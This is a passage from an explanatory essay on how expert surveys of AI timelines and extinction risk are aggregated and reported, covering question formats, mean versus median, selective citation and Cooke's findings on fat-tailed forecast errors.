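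Adamczewski rates both choices as having a high impact, but has only "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. The choice of curve, which takes up much of the reanalysis, had a minimal effect, even though the case for changing it is stronger than for any other part of the method.

The reanalysis also changed the graph to show how much individual respondents disagree. The ESPAI team shades a 95% confidence interval for its average curve, which is narrow because the survey had 1,714 respondents, even though they disagree widely. Adamczewski shades the middle half of the individual curves, because a band containing 95% of them would cover almost the whole graph. For automation by 2048, the middle half runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance, and for automation by 2103 it runs from 25% to 100%.

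### One figure for several formats

The headline estimate of 2047 gives equal weight to answers in years and answers in percentages. Answers in years reach a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040, while answers in percentages reach it in 2057. The headline estimate would move by up to ten years if someone showed that one format was more accurate.

The two ESPAI formats give different answers, so their average is right only if one is too early by as much as the other is too late. Nobody knows whether the errors cancel, and both formats may give dates that are too late.

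Adamczewski defends averaging on the practical grounds that someone planning a pension system or a research budget needs one curve, and that scientists routinely average things that are alike in some ways and different in others. Adamczewski also wants the separate results to remain available.

The objection is that a single date looks like something experts believe, when it depends heavily on the mix of questions. Adamczewski accepts that the mix also affects the shaded range. Some of the distance between 1% and 60% exists because people answered different versions of the question, so it is misleading to call all of it disagreement among experts.

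Reporting the headline year alongside the result for each question format would give both sides most of what they want. Writing "2047 (2040 when people answer in years, 2057 when they answer in percentages)" adds about a dozen words, and the ESPAI papers already give the numbers. The occupations date needs more care because it may describe a different event.

For extinction, AI Impacts combines the wordings by logic instead of by averaging. Extinction within 100 years or through loss of control is still extinction, so AI Impacts concludes from the three medians (5%, 5% and 10%) that the median researcher puts the overall risk at 5% or more. But by the same argument, the 10% median for the loss-of-control version implies a median of at least 10% for the general question, and it was 5%. The "at least 5%" conclusion avoids this contradiction only because 5% is the lowest of the medians.

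### Which date people quote

Readers may see only one date even when both are published. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey's preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Of those, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

Seven articles is a very small sample, but if a coin toss had decided the date in each of the six that quote only one, all six would have given the earlier date only 1 time in 64. The writers needn't have been trying to alarm anyone, since the HLMI date comes first in the abstract, more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, and "every task" sounds closer to what most writers mean by AGI.

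The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* shows a subtler version of the problem. It gives both dates, but leads with 2047 and explains the later one by saying that full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". But the ESPAI question instructed respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". A reader of the review would reasonably conclude that the two dates don't conflict.

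Adamczewski suggests quoting two points on one curve, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is harder to misuse than a single year, but it depends on the merged curve and on using the median, the choice Adamczewski is least confident in.

### The average answer and the typical answer

The choice between mean and median matters even more for extinction estimates, which involve no curve. In 2023, researchers' median answer to the general question about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and their mean answer was 16.2%. Grace and colleagues also report that 47% of the researchers gave at least 10%. All three figures are correct, but a writer can make the survey sound calm or alarming by choosing among them.

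The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Half of respondents said 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged more than 27% to bring the overall mean to 16.2%.

The median is the answer of the researcher in the middle. The mean, which is three times as high, is the better figure for someone who has no idea which researcher is right and wants to treat them all as equally likely to be right, as a government weighing the cost of a safety programme might. But the mean is also affected by every "50%" that really means "I don't know", and the survey gives no way to tell those from considered answers.

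The median has a different weakness. Because people round to 5% and 10%, it can stay the same while opinions change. When researchers divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, their median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

### When more experts make the average worse

Averaging usually helps because individual errors partly cancel. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, argues that this fails for many single-number expert forecasts. In *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), Cooke examined 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels, all about quantities whose true values later became known. The errors were "fat-tailed", meaning that enormous errors were common enough to outweigh the rest.

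Cooke illustrates this with 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1. Their running average soon settles near 0.5. If we replace each number with its inverse, so that 0.1 becomes 10 and 0.001 becomes 1,000, the running average never settles, however many numbers we add, because sooner or later another number very close to zero produces an enormous inverse and pushes the average up again.

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that making an expert panel larger or more diverse worsens the combination of their single-number forecasts, but improves the panel's accuracy when the experts give probability distributions. In an earlier set of 49 panels, the average of the experts' central estimates had an error of 1,472 times the true value, averaged over the questions. Pooling the experts' distributions with equal weights and taking the median reduced the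 average error to 3.8 times the true value. Giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions reduced it to 2.2 times.

The figure of 1,472 overstates the problem, because dividing an error by a true value close to zero makes the error look huge. To check for this, Cooke left out true values below 0.1 in the 40 panels, and the average error still grew as more forecasts came in.

The problem looks milder in other data. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* covers 73 data sets with more than 169,000 estimates. It finds more large errors than a bell curve allows, but mostly of a kind that still lets averages settle as estimates are added, and it suggests using the midpoint between the mean and the median. Diebold (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, found that averaging more than 5 to 10 forecasters does little to improve forecasts of growth and inflation, so extra forecasters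 are unnecessary but not harmful. Economists rarely disagree about next year's inflation by a factor of a thousand, but AI researchers' dates run from a few years away to never, so Cooke's warning applies more strongly to AI timelines.

The ESPAI team avoids this problem by pooling curves, as Cooke recommends, although it doesn't weight researchers by their record. The AI Futures Project combined the forecasts it had collected about AI progress in 2025 by taking the median of the forecasters' medians. Cooke advises against combining single numbers by any rule. The inverted random numbers don't support going that far, because about half of them are always below 2, so their median settles near 2. However, taking the median of medians discards everything the forecasters said about their own uncertainty.

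Estimates of the probability of extinction can have fat tails when expressed as odds, but not as percentages, which can't exceed 100%. If one person says 1 in 20 and another says 1 in a million, averaging the two probabilities gives 2.5%, or 1 in 40. Averaging the numbers after "1 in" gives 1 in 500,010. With an odd number of people, the median is the same person's answer in either format.
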